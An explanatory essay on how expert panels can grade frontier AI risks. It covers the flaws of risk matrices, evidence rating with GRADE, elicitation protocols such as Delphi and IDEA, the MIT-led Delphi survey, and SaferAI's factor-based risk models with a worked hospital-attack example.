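Many organisations combine probability and severity in a risk matrix, a table with likelihood bands on one side, severity bands on the other and a grade in each cell. Suppose a 5–25% chance of $10–100 million in damage is graded "medium", and a chance above 25% of the same damage is graded "high". A fraud scheme with a 24% chance of causing $90 million in damage is then a medium risk, with an expected loss of $21.6 million. One with a 26% chance of causing $11 million in damage is a high risk, with an expected loss of about $2.9 million.

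Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that such reversals are a general problem. Krisper retells one of Cox's examples, which uses a US military standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another spills 10 pounds once a week. The first leak loses more fuel, 52.5 pounds a week, but it is rated medium and the second high, because both arguably count as frequent and the small spills get a lower severity rating.

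If risk is probability times severity, every cell of a risk matrix contains risks of different sizes, because combinations with equal risk lie on downward curves that cut across the rectangular cells. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post on Cox's proof, explains that if every risk in a red cell must exceed every risk in a green one, red and green cells cannot share an edge. The equal-risk curve through the middle of a shared edge would have some green points above it and some red points below, so some green risks would exceed some red ones. Two further rules about consistency leave only one way to colour a three-by-three matrix, with green along the bottom row and left column, red in the top right corner and yellow everywhere else.

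The bottom row matters for frontier AI because it includes improbable catastrophes. In Cox's scheme it has to be green because its probabilities extend down to zero, where even an enormous harm has a tiny expected loss. A panel that wants to distinguish a 1-in-100 catastrophe from a 1-in-a-million one therefore needs several narrow probability bands at the low end.

Matrices do worst when the more probable harms are milder. Suppose severity and probability both run from 0 to 1 and always add up to 0.75, and a two-by-two matrix splits each scale at 0.5. A risk with severity 0.1 and probability 0.65 is "medium" because its probability is in the upper half, but its expected harm is only 0.065. A risk with 0.375 on both scales is "low", with an expected harm of 0.14. Every medium risk in this example has a lower expected harm than every low one, so the matrix ranks them less accurately than a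 coin toss would.

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested this concern with Canadian data on twelve infections that blood transfusions can transmit. The more severe infections were indeed rarer, with a correlation of −0.81. The grade "low" covered risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. But every risk graded medium was larger than every risk graded low, and the researchers found larger risks graded below smaller ones only after adding invented cases based on a curve fitted to the data. The problem is therefore real but may be less common in practice than the theory suggests. Data on twelve infections cannot show how common it is for AI, where the same pattern may well hold, with small frauds frequent and catastrophes rare.

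Matrix ratings also depend heavily on who assigns them. In *Further thoughts on the utility of risk matrices*, Ball and Watt (2013) found that assessors could give the same leisure or travel hazard vastly different ratings, and that the ratings still varied widely after lengthy reflection. They attribute much of this variation to differences in worldview that assessors seldom acknowledge. Clear boundaries between grades may not remove this disagreement.

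Defenders mostly value matrices as aids to discussion. Julian Talbot (2018), a practitioner, accepts that matrices can mislead when inexperienced or biased people use them, but finds them effective for getting timely results in a facilitated workshop. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* recommends them as a quick way to direct attention to the most significant issues. Vatanpour and colleagues oppose abandoning matrices entirely but say that their results should inform a decision and never replace it.

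Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, ran two randomised experiments with 2,699 people in total and found that matrices were not always better than a short text at conveying risk. People compared risks more accurately when the axes were labelled 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5, which made it clearer that each band was about five times the one before. Even with a redesigned matrix whose cells grow with the risk, people answered only 11 of 18 comparison questions correctly, according to *Which risk should I fix?*, a leaflet from the Winton Centre in Cambridge, where the researchers worked.

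Krisper would replace risk matrices with fully numerical methods. For frontier AI the numbers are often guesses, but a panel that makes those guesses anyway loses information if it records only which matrix cell each risk falls in. It can instead record each probability and severity estimate, rank the risks by those estimates, and use a matrix, if at all, only to present the result.

### What to put on the axis

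An AI version of the burning ember diagram needs something to replace temperature. Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is easy to measure, but developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount. Experts in the Oxford survey largely agreed (average 1.20) that compute should not be the only basis for calling a risk unacceptable.

A capability index, which merges many test scores into one number, is closer to what matters, but AI capabilities are uneven. A model that scores 90 in programming and 30 in biology has the same average as one with the scores reversed, although the first is more worrying for cyberattacks and the second for biological weapons. An index would also not reflect changes in the outside world. Caputo and colleagues note that the risk from an unchanged model can rise when a skilled new group of attackers appears or someone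 finds a new way around its safeguards.

Scale of use, such as the number of people or companies that rely on a model, suits harms that grow with exposure, like fraud or bad medical advice. In a public consultation that ran alongside the survey, 14 participants suggested thresholds based on deployment context and user reach. But scale of use doesn't show who the users are. A single capable terrorist group would hardly change the total, and a dangerous model that a company uses only internally would score near zero.

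Calendar time is the easiest axis to read, and policymakers plan by it. But the risk at a given date depends on progress in AI, adoption, new defences and new laws. If two experts disagree about the risk in 2030, readers cannot tell whether they expect different models or different consequences from the same models. Grading risk by date also requires experts to forecast how fast AI will advance, whereas climate experts avoid having to forecast warming by grading risk at a given temperature.

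The best compromise is probably a separate diagram for each kind of risk, with an axis that describes a few levels of the relevant capability. For cyberattacks, the levels might run from "helps a skilled attacker write code" to "breaks into a well-defended network unaided". The caption would state the assumed scale of use, safeguards and defences. Forecasters could mark when they expect models to reach each level, and someone who disagreed with their dates could still use the grades. The levels would not be evenly spaced, so readers should not treat the distance between two of them as a measurement.

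### Building the evidence table

An evidence table is a shared list of findings for the experts, like the land panel's database but with a quality rating for each finding. Without one, organisers cannot tell whether two experts disagree about the evidence or have read different things.

The search rule specifies which databases, developers' reports and incident collections the organisers will search, the search terms and the cutoff date. The inclusion rule specifies which results to include. A panel on cyberattacks might include every test of a model released in the past year and every incident with direct evidence of AI use, and exclude opinion pieces. It should apply the same criteria to studies that found no effect. It can keep older tests if the table labels them as older, since a capability test mostly shows the least a model can do.

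For each finding, someone then extracts the exact claim, the model and version, the tools it had, whether safeguards were on, the comparison group, the result with its margin of error, and who paid for the work. A second person should independently extract a sample, which might have caught the inconsistent crop-yield figures in the land report's tables. The margin of error is often missing. In the research on AI hiring tools that Wilson and colleagues reviewed, 75% of the results had no estimate of variability. Extractors can sometimes calculate it. For example, if a model solves 30 of 50 independent tasks, its score is 60%, with a 95% interval from about 46% to 74%.

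Double counting is a particular danger in this field. A developer may publish a test result that is then repeated in a news story and a government report, so a careless search counts one experiment as three findings. Suppose an expert gives a hazard a 20% chance of being real, and the test result is three times as likely if the hazard is real as if it is not. Counting the result once raises the probability to 43%, but counting it three times raises it to 87%. To prevent this, organisers can give each experiment or incident one row and list all the reports of it there. Two laboratories that run the same benchmark should have separate rows, with a note that any faulty questions affect both results.

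### Rating the evidence with GRADE

GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) is a widely used system for rating evidence in medicine. Reviewers rate all the evidence on one outcome together as high, moderate, low or very low. According to *Navigation Support during Transitions in Care for Persons with Complex Care Needs*, a review that used GRADE, "high" means that reviewers are very confident the true effect is close to the estimate, and "very low" means that the true effect is likely to be substantially different from it.

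Evidence from randomised trials, which assign people to groups by chance, generally starts at high, and evidence from observational studies starts at low. Reviewers lower the rating for any of five reasons:

- **risk of bias:** flaws in how researchers designed or ran the studies;
- **inconsistency:** results that differ without explanation;
- **indirectness:** people, treatments or outcomes that differ from those in the question;
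- **imprecision:** too few people or events to narrow down the effect;
- **publication bias:** signs that researchers published some results and held back others.

They can raise it if the effect is very large, if it grows with the dose, or if the likely biases would have hidden the effect rather than created it.

Studies disagree on how consistently people apply these rules. Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues (2012), in *From the Trenches*, had pairs of experienced reviewers independently rate the evidence in three medical reviews. They measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for chance:

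κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed share of matching ratings and pₑ the share expected by chance. Two raters who match 70% of the time when chance alone would give 50% have a kappa of 0.4. For the overall rating, kappa was 0.44 in one review and only 0.18 in another. In the remaining review, where one rater gave every item the same rating, the pair matched 58% of the time. Agreement on imprecision was poor throughout, with kappas of about 0.2, while agreement on inconsistency reached 0.84 in one review.

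Several of the disagreements arose because nobody had fixed the rules beforehand. To judge precision, reviewers needed to know how large an effect would matter to patients, and Hartling and colleagues found it critical to set that threshold in advance. Reviewers also differed in how they used "very low", with some applying it to weak evidence and others only to cases with no evidence.

Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues (2013) reached a more favourable conclusion in *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence*. Their raters completed two training exercises, recorded a first impression of the evidence for 16 outcomes and then rated it with GRADE, so the researchers could compare GRADE with unaided judgement. The training may explain part of the difference from Hartling's results, though the two studies also used different evidence. A review closer to AI, *Concerns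 of Using Large Language Models in Health Care Research and Practice* (2026), reports kappas of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0 for three pairs of reviewers. One reviewer belonged to all three pairs, so these figures are weak evidence of how well a new team would agree.

A panel on frontier AI could adapt the system along these lines:

| Evidence | Starting level | Main reasons to lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Low | They measure capability, not harm; models may have seen the questions in training |
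| Randomised trials with people | High | Few participants; students stand in for criminals; the task is a simulation |
| Incident reports | Low | Selective reporting; unclear contribution from AI |
| Developers' own tests | Same as for outsiders' tests of that kind | The developer chooses what to publish; outsiders cannot repeat the test |

GRADE's reasons for raising a rating can also apply. For example, if fraud losses rose sharply soon after a new model came out, and rose most where people used the model most, incident reports would deserve more weight than usual.

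The panel should rate narrow claims. A good trial might provide high-quality evidence that a model doubles the share of novices who can break into a test network, but this is only indirect evidence about hospital networks, and the panel needs a risk model to link the two. If the panel rated only the claim about the final catastrophe, almost everything would be rated "very low", and the experts could not see which parts of the argument had good support.

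## Choosing experts and collecting their judgements

Once the organisers have a question and an evidence table, they choose experts and decide how to collect their judgements, for example in an open meeting or by private vote. Both choices can change the grade. According to Zommers and colleagues, specifying them can reduce bias and make results easier to reproduce.

### Who belongs on the panel

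The organisers can begin with a written list of possible panel members drawn from named sources, such as researchers whose studies are in the evidence table and the staff of relevant agencies. They can then apply an eligibility rule and either invite everyone who qualifies or draw names from that group at random. They should record who declines. If they invite only people they know, nobody else can assemble a comparable panel to check the result.

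*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey led by researchers at MIT, required its 272 experts to have at least two years in a relevant job or at least three substantive research contributions. This excludes people who know little about the subject, but it does not identify good forecasters. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) cites research from many fields in which experience, qualifications, self-ratings and peer recommendations did not predict how accurately people judged uncertain quantities. It distinguishes between knowing a subject, applying that knowledge to new circumstances and expressing it in numbers. A distinguished virologist may never have practised expressing knowledge in numbers. Organisers therefore do better to recruit a varied group and train it in probabilities than to look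 for the most eminent person available.

Few people know both frontier AI and a field such as biosecurity. To estimate how much a model would help someone make a pathogen, an expert has to know what the model can do and where laboratory work usually fails. Learning where laboratory work fails takes years of experience, and keeping up with models means testing systems that change every few months. Some of this knowledge is secret because it could help an attacker or belongs to a developer. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, by the research organisation SaferAI, suggests that the shortage may be worse in biology than in cybersecurity, which is closer to AI.

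A panel can include both AI specialists and biologists and let them question each other. Or the organisers can divide the question, asking AI specialists which laboratory tasks a model can help with and biologists what a novice could achieve with that help. The biologists then need an exact description of the help, or they will each imagine a different model.

Only nine members of the MIT-led panel, 4% of those who gave an employer, worked at a frontier AI company. Leaving out developers' staff loses information, but including them lets them influence a grade that affects their employer. As a compromise, employees could present evidence and answer factual questions but not grade their own company's models. Every member should declare employers, funders, investments and any public campaigning on AI risk, since someone who has spent years warning about a danger also has an interest in how it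 is graded.

Discussion works best in groups of fewer than ten, according to *Co‐designing and building an expert‐elicited non‐parametric Bayesian network model*, a study of how an oyster parasite spreads. Its organisers split 18 experts into two groups, each with its own facilitator and a similar mix of people. Panels also need spare members because some will leave. In the MIT-led study, 214 of the 272 experts (79%) completed all three rounds. At that rate, a panel would need to start with about sixteen people to get twelve final answers. Dropout can also create false agreement if those who leave are mostly the ones who disagreed, so a panel's organisers should compare the first answers of people who left and people who stayed.

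### Delphi, SHELF and the classical model

Experts who talk until they agree may end up with the view of the most senior or most talkative person, who may not be the best informed. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* cites evidence that more confident individuals are no more accurate on average. The four best-known protocols all address this by having each expert answer in private first.

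The first two rounds of the IPCC's land panel followed the pattern of the Delphi method, in which experts answer privately, see an anonymous summary of the answers and can then revise their own. The cycle repeats for a set number of rounds or until the answers stop changing. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), a paper on simulating such panels with language models, credits Delphi with establishing the core principles that later protocols built on. The method suits large panels spread over many countries because nobody has to meet. But two experts who interpret a question differently may never find out, and some may move towards the group's average only to avoid standing out.

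SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, suits a small panel that has to estimate a few important quantities in detail. The experts start with a shared dossier of evidence. Each then privately gives a plausible range for the quantity, a median (the value it is equally likely to fall above or below) and quartiles, which split each half into two equally likely parts. A facilitator fits a probability curve to each expert's answers and shows all the curves to the group. After discussing the differences, the experts agree on one curve that represents what a rational, impartial observer would believe after listening to them. Imagining this observer makes it easier for experts to accept a group answer without giving up their own opinions. A forceful member can still sway the agreed curve, so SHELF depends heavily on a good facilitator. The land panel also ended with agreed ranges, even where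 the private answers had not converged.

Roger Cooke's classical model adds a test of the experts. The organisers write calibration questions whose answers they know, or soon will, but the experts do not. They ask these alongside the target questions, which nobody can yet answer. For each question, an expert estimates a low value that the true answer has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a high value that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. On twenty calibration questions, the true answer should fall outside a well-calibrated expert's range about twice. If it falls outside twelve times, the expert's ranges are much too narrow. The organisers can then give more weight to experts who score better on the calibration questions.

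The test only works if the experts have not seen the answers. In the oyster study, two specialists helped write the 15 calibration questions and so could not join the panel. For frontier AI, organisers could ask experts to predict an upcoming model's benchmark scores, or the number of incidents a database will record next quarter. Such questions resolve quickly, but someone who predicts benchmark scores well may have no special insight into rare catastrophes. The classical model therefore fits best when the target questions are about things similar to those people have already measured.

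### IDEA and its four-part question

IDEA grew out of requests from the Australian government for help with biosecurity decisions. The name stands for its steps, which Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, set out in this order:

1. **Investigate:** the experts clarify the question, research it and privately give a first estimate.
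2. **Discuss:** they see how their estimates compare with the others and go over the evidence and the wording with a facilitator.
3. **Estimate:** each privately gives a second and final estimate.
4. **Aggregate:** the organisers combine the final estimates mathematically.

Experts using IDEA hold a discussion to share evidence, test the reasoning and catch ambiguous wording, but unlike in SHELF, they are not asked to agree. IDEA suits panels that can hold at least one discussion, even by email, and whose organisers want to preserve disagreement.

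For quantities, IDEA uses a question in four parts. Suppose 100 criminal groups with access to a certain AI model each try to break into a different hospital's network. The organisers ask each expert for:

- the lowest plausible number of successful break-ins;
- the highest plausible number;
- a best guess;
- how sure the expert is, from 50% to 100%, that the true number lies between the lowest and highest.

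An expert might answer 5, 26, 12 and 70%. If the expert answers ten similar questions with 70% certainty, about seven of the ranges should contain the truth. The 70% describes one person's range and is different from the "medium confidence" in a graded risk summary. The scale starts at 50% because a lower figure would mean that the truth probably lies outside the range, which is seldom what an expert means.

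Experts give ranges at different levels of certainty, so analysts usually convert the ranges to a common level before comparing them. A simple method stretches each side of the range in proportion to the level. Suppose an expert's best guess is 12, with a 70% range of 5 to 26. To convert the range to 80%, analysts multiply the distance from the best guess to each end by 80/70. The lower end becomes 12 − 7 × 80/70 = 4, and the upper end becomes 12 + 14 × 80/70 = 28. The method is approximate, because the width of a range need not grow in proportion to the level of certainty.

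The question about a shutdown at an EU hospital needs a different form because it concerns a single event. Asking experts how sure they are of a probability would mean asking for the probability of a probability, which people find confusing. For such questions, experts using IDEA give only their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability.

The order of the parts is meant to reduce anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one already has in mind. An expert who starts with a best guess of 12 may produce a range by adding and subtracting a little. Asking for the extremes first makes the expert consider how the attacks might go unusually badly or well. The word "plausible" discourages safe but useless answers such as 0 and 100.

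Experts are overconfident when they give ranges that are too narrow for their stated certainty. In earlier research cited by Hemming and colleagues (2018), the four-part format reduced overconfidence. One likely reason is that experts can choose a range that feels natural and then say how confident they are in it, whereas the classical model requires them to find the exact values that match 5% and 95%.

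Private answers help prevent one member from dominating the group. The *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, which used IDEA to identify emerging issues in biology, kept scores anonymous in both rounds so that peer pressure would not distort them. A persuasive speaker can still change minds during the discussion. This is welcome if the speaker has brought new evidence, and the written reasons help outsiders judge whether that happened.

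The evidence table can anchor the experts' estimates. The IDEA guide by Hemming and colleagues recommends withholding background information until after the first round, so that experts begin with their own reasoning and sources. In its work on AI-assisted cyberattacks, SaferAI instead gave experts as much context as possible at the start. SaferAI's approach is probably better for frontier AI, since experts without common data may rely on whatever they read last. But the table should contain only findings, with no suggested probability for the target question.

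SaferAI also tested whether a reviewer would accept whatever numbers it gave him. It sent a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to review, three of which it had falsified along with their explanations. He objected to all three. This is reassuring, but the test involved only one person, in the field where AI risk is easiest to quantify, and large falsifications are easier to notice than a slightly wrong starting estimate.

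The main drawback of IDEA is the time it takes. The guide advises at most 15–20 questions in a day of face-to-face work. For SaferAI's model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, experts estimated each of ten factors at five levels of AI capability. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) puts the total at 50 estimates per expert, each with a range and a written reason, over at least two rounds. The experts worked remotely over weeks or months. Organisers with many questions can recruit more people and give each group a share, but then no group sees the whole problem.

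### Do structured protocols improve accuracy?

The 2018 study by Hemming and colleagues tested IDEA on questions about the Great Barrier Reef. The researchers invited 305 people by email and randomly assigned the 76 participants, whose expertise varied, to eight groups. Participants used the four-part format to estimate 14 quantities that monitoring programmes would soon measure, such as the density of a coral-eating starfish, the commercial catch of coral trout and the number of days with water above 28°C. When the measurements came in, the researchers scored the answers for accuracy (how close the best guess was), calibration (how often the range contained the truth) and informativeness (how narrow the range was).

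The groups' pooled answers almost always beat those of individuals, and both individuals and groups improved after the discussion. The success of the groups is weaker evidence for IDEA than it looks, because some of it follows from arithmetic. If a group's answer is the average of its members' answers, then

(group's error)² = average of members' squared errors − variance of members' answers.

Suppose the truth is 18 and two people answer 10 and 30. Their squared errors are 64 and 144, which average 104. Subtracting the variance of their answers, 100, gives 4, the squared error of their average answer, 20. Because variance cannot be negative, the squared error of a group's average answer can never exceed the average squared error of its members, with or without a protocol. Organisers should want a varied panel because if everybody makes the same mistake, the variance is zero and averaging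 does not help.

The improvement after discussion is more informative, because the arithmetic does not guarantee it. The researchers attribute it partly to removing ambiguous wording. But all the groups used IDEA, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of discussion from that of a second chance to think and look things up.

Other studies had similar results. The IDEA guide cites research from a forecasting tournament, funded by a US intelligence research agency from 2011, in which adding one discussion to a standard Delphi process made answers more accurate. According to the *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, IDEA also did well in early comparisons with prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* reports that groups using IDEA have accurately predicted which research findings other scientists could replicate. That paper's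 recommendations and much of the evidence for IDEA come from people who developed the protocol, so tests by outsiders would be valuable.

Researchers could check the answers to all these questions within a few years at most, unlike the answers to questions about AI catastrophes. The case for using a protocol for AI catastrophes is that misread questions and deference to loud colleagues distort judgements on any subject. The resulting probabilities may still be far from the truth.

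### The MIT-led Delphi study

The largest of these exercises on AI risk is the Delphi study that produced *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026. The researchers recruited experts from 37 countries through a database of specialists, referrals from participants, professional networks and a public self-nomination form. The experts answered online in September, October and November 2025. In the second and third rounds, they saw charts of the group's previous answers, anonymized comments from other participants and AI-written summaries of those comments.

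The study covered 24 risks, from discrimination and fraud to weapons and AI systems that pursue their own goals. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. For each, they spread their 100 points over the five severity levels to show how much harm they expected by September 2030. The levels cover ten kinds of harm, including these two:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
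| Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000–1 million |
| Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1–100 million |
| Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million–10 billion |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more |

A harm also counts as catastrophic if, for example, democracy collapses worldwide or several countries lose power. The experts made each estimate twice, once for each of two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue what they are doing but add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

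Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a chance of catastrophe of at least 10% on average. With pragmatic mitigations, five risks remained above 10%, and all 24 were still at 5% or more. These are the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | With mitigations |
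|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

The other two risks above 10% with mitigations were environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%). The average severities in the table are too close for the order of the five risks to matter much. The intervals show how much the averages might change with a different sample of similar experts, but they do not account for the possibility that such experts are wrong as a group.

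The experts also rated who is exposed to each risk and who should deal with it. They considered AI users and the wider public the most vulnerable, and gave most of the responsibility to governments, regulators, standards bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI. Among industries, they thought information, finance and national security were the most exposed.

The researchers warn against combining the probabilities to conclude that the experts think a catastrophe is likely. They never asked for the chance of at least one catastrophe, and the outcomes are probably correlated. If 18 catastrophes each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%, but if all 18 categories described the same event, it would be 10%. The categories do overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both "dangerous capabilities"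 and "weapons and cyberattacks", so two of the percentages may partly describe the same event.

The article's main text does not report how far the severity estimates moved between rounds, which is a significant omission for a Delphi study. Readers cannot tell whether the experts persuaded each other or mostly kept their first answers, which the survey form made easy by filling in each person's earlier answers. Others can check this in the public data. The definition of consensus for the vulnerability and responsibility ratings is also slightly inconsistent. The methods section defines it as at least 90% of answers within one point of the median and more than 60% on the median itself, but the supplement gives the second figure as 50%.

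### How much weight the MIT-led results can bear

People who worry about AI may be more willing to spend hours on a survey about its risks. The researchers invited 826 people through the two recruitment channels they could track, and 163 took part, about 20%. Suppose half of those invited would put the probability of some catastrophe at 20% and the other half at 5%, for an average of 12.5%. If 30% of the more worried half accepted and only 10% of the others did, the overall response rate would still be 20%, but the panel's average would be about 16%. Further rounds would not correct this, because the people who declined would not be in them. The researchers acknowledge the problem and add that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than proven forecasters do. North America and Europe also supplied 79% of the panel members who gave a region.

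Expertise was partly self-declared. Based on the study's table of expertise, the average member claimed relevant knowledge of more than eight of the 24 risks. Some risks still had few raters. Only 34 people rated environmental harm, one of the five risks that stayed above 10% with mitigations, while 163 rated lack of transparency.

The broad categories are a more serious problem for anyone turning the results into grades. "Weapons and cyberattacks" ranges from national autonomous weapons programmes to a lone criminal with an ordinary chatbot. Two experts who give it 5% and 40% may disagree about the risk or may be thinking of different attacks. One participant asked in a comment whether the survey meant the total harm or the difference from a world without AI, an ambiguity about baselines that a well-specified question removes. The researchers deliberately kept the description of "pragmatic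 mitigations" short, and they accept that experts may have imagined different policies.

The definition of catastrophe is also broad, covering either a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion. That equates each death with $100,000, while US government agencies typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million. By that standard, the financial threshold is over 100 times lower than the one for deaths. A 21% chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks might therefore mostly reflect expensive computer crime, and readers who picture a million deaths will misunderstand it. The researchers raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after a pilot test because some risks already cause more damage than that each year. This left losses between $10 billion and $100 billion without a level.

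Narrower categories would have lengthened an already demanding survey. Each risk required 30 answers (two severity estimates, 21 vulnerability ratings and seven responsibility ratings), so someone who rated eight risks had to give 240. Many of these were quick ratings on a five-point scale, much easier than IDEA's four-part questions, but tired people may still start giving every risk similar answers. SaferAI instead collected 50 careful estimates for a single kind of ransomware attack, which don't cover the other 23 risks on the MIT list. A panel with limited time could use a broad survey to choose a few risks and then ask a smaller group precise questions about them.

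The ranking also depends on the question experts are asked. Overreliance on AI ranked twentieth by severity, but eighth when all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks, and the concentration of power, ranked near the top on both measures, which makes them safer choices for closer study.

The percentages need more caution because, according to a footnote in the article, they are averages of personal beliefs, not calibrated frequencies. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's web page, leaves this caveat out of its headline, which states that 18 of the 24 risks "carry" a probability of at least 10%. Averages can also hide disagreement. If nine experts say 2% and one says 90%, the average is 10.8%, which none of them believes. The researchers report that the experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe,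 so a summary based on this study should show the spread of answers next to the average.

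## Estimating a risk in parts

The MIT-led panel gave one set of answers for a category as broad as weapons and cyberattacks. Organisers can instead ask experts about the steps that lead to a harm, such as how many criminals will attempt an attack and how often they will succeed, and calculate the total risk from their answers. This chain of estimates is called a risk model. Asking for the whole risk is quicker and lets experts draw on everything they know, but outsiders cannot see how they reached their answer. A risk model takes much more work, but it helps to show where experts disagree.

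### SaferAI's six steps

SaferAI designed the method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* for harms that result from a series of steps, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. SaferAI does not claim that the method works for diffuse harms like unemployment.

The organisers start by choosing scenarios, each of which combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack. SaferAI's example lists for cybercrime produce 560 combinations, far too many to estimate. SaferAI keeps those that are plausible, have been common in the past and would probably change if attackers had AI. This selection favours familiar attacks, so organisers can easily miss a wholly new kind.

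They then split each scenario into factors. For deliberate misuse, the basic form is

annual loss = actors × attempts per actor × probability of success × damage per success.

They usually split the probability of success further, into steps that must all succeed. Each step's probability assumes the earlier steps have worked, so the organisers can multiply the probabilities. If attackers have two independent routes and need only one to work, the combined probability is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), so routes with a 20% and a 30% chance together give 44%. SaferAI stops splitting once an expert can estimate a step, and leaves out steps that attackers could skip.

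The next step is to estimate a baseline, the value of each factor if attackers make no significant use of AI. SaferAI takes its figures from police, government agencies and security companies, and asks a specialist to check them. The data are incomplete, especially on success rates, because attackers seldom publicise their failures and victims often don't disclose attacks.

To include AI in the estimate, the organisers need indicators they can measure as models improve. SaferAI considered incident reports and trials that compare people working with and without AI, but chose benchmarks because they are cheap and can be used on many models. A suitable benchmark has tasks that resemble a step in the attack and can be ranked by difficulty. The best models should still score well below the maximum.

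Experts then map the indicators to the factors. For each of about five benchmark tasks, they estimate the value of a factor, assuming that the task is the hardest an AI model can reliably solve (more than nine times out of ten) and that the attackers have full access to the model. They use the IDEA protocol and give a range as well as a best guess. Organisers can later use a new model's benchmark results to look up its estimated risk without recruiting another panel. The map stops being useful once models solve every task, because further progress no longer changes the score.

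Finally, a computer simulation combines the factors. Each run picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from a probability curve fitted to that expert's answers, and multiplies the values. Many runs together produce a distribution of annual losses. Because each run uses only one expert's answers, an expert who is pessimistic about every factor produces consistently pessimistic totals.

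Simulation is better than multiplying best guesses because many ranges are lopsided. For amounts such as damage, SaferAI uses a curve with a mean of (a + 4m + b)/6, where a is the minimum, m the most likely value and b the maximum. If an attack is most likely to cause $5 million in damage but could cause from $2 million to $20 million, the mean is $7 million.

### An invented example

Suppose a panel estimates the yearly loss from attacks that shut down hospitals' computers:

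| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 20 | 30 |
| Attempts per group per year | 10 | 20 |
| Probability of success | 2% | 3% |
| Damage per success | $5 million | $6 million |
| **Annual loss** | **$20 million** | **$108 million** |

AI at most doubles any one factor, but the combined effect multiplies the annual loss by 5.4 (1.5 × 2 × 1.5 × 1.2). The probability of success is the product of the chances of three steps. Without AI, attackers have a 20% chance of getting in, then a 25% chance of going unnoticed and a 40% chance of shutting the computers down, which gives a 2% chance of success. AI raises the first two chances to 25% and 30%, which raises the probability of success to 3%.

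The panel can also work out how much each factor contributes to the increase. SaferAI does this with logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. The doubling of attempts accounts for 41% of the increase (ln 2/ln 5.4), and the greater damage for 11%. Hospitals might therefore look first at measures that make repeated attempts harder.

Suppose the experts' 90% range for each factor runs from half their estimate to twice it. For the number of groups with AI, for example, the range is 15 to 60. If the errors in the four factors are independent, they partly cancel out. If the errors also follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for the annual loss runs from a quarter of $108 million to four times that, or $27–432 million.

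But the errors may all be in the same direction, perhaps because the experts have misjudged AI's abilities in general. In the extreme case, the range runs from a sixteenth of $108 million to sixteen times that, or about $7 million to $1.7 billion. The median is still $108 million, but the mean rises from about $154 million to $447 million.

### The 2025 pilot

SaferAI first tried the mapping step on a single factor. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group would be to succeed in creating malware with help from increasingly capable AI models. They used five tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 security puzzles. The fastest human teams had solved the easiest of the five in seven minutes and the hardest in five and a half hours.

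The organisers told the experts that the group had a 25% chance of success without AI, a figure from professional forecasters. For each puzzle, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read the material and give an estimate, five to discuss it and two and a half to revise it.

Of the twenty people invited, eleven accepted and seven answered every question. The researchers excluded the answers of two experts who had misunderstood the question. The experts put the chance of success at 30–35% with the models of the time, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles.

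Much of that spread came from a split between two discussion groups. One group thought that an AI model able to solve hard puzzles would greatly help criminals with limited skills. The other thought it would help little, because developing real malware involves many connected problems, while each puzzle involves only one. For the fourth puzzle, the three remaining experts in the first group gave final estimates of 55%, 60% and 60%, while the two in the second group both gave 33%.

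On that puzzle, discussion widened the gap between the groups' averages from 18 percentage points to 25. Someone who saw only one group's answers would have thought that the experts largely agreed. This suggests that a second panel might not reproduce the first panel's grade, though five people are too few to show how often such splits occur.

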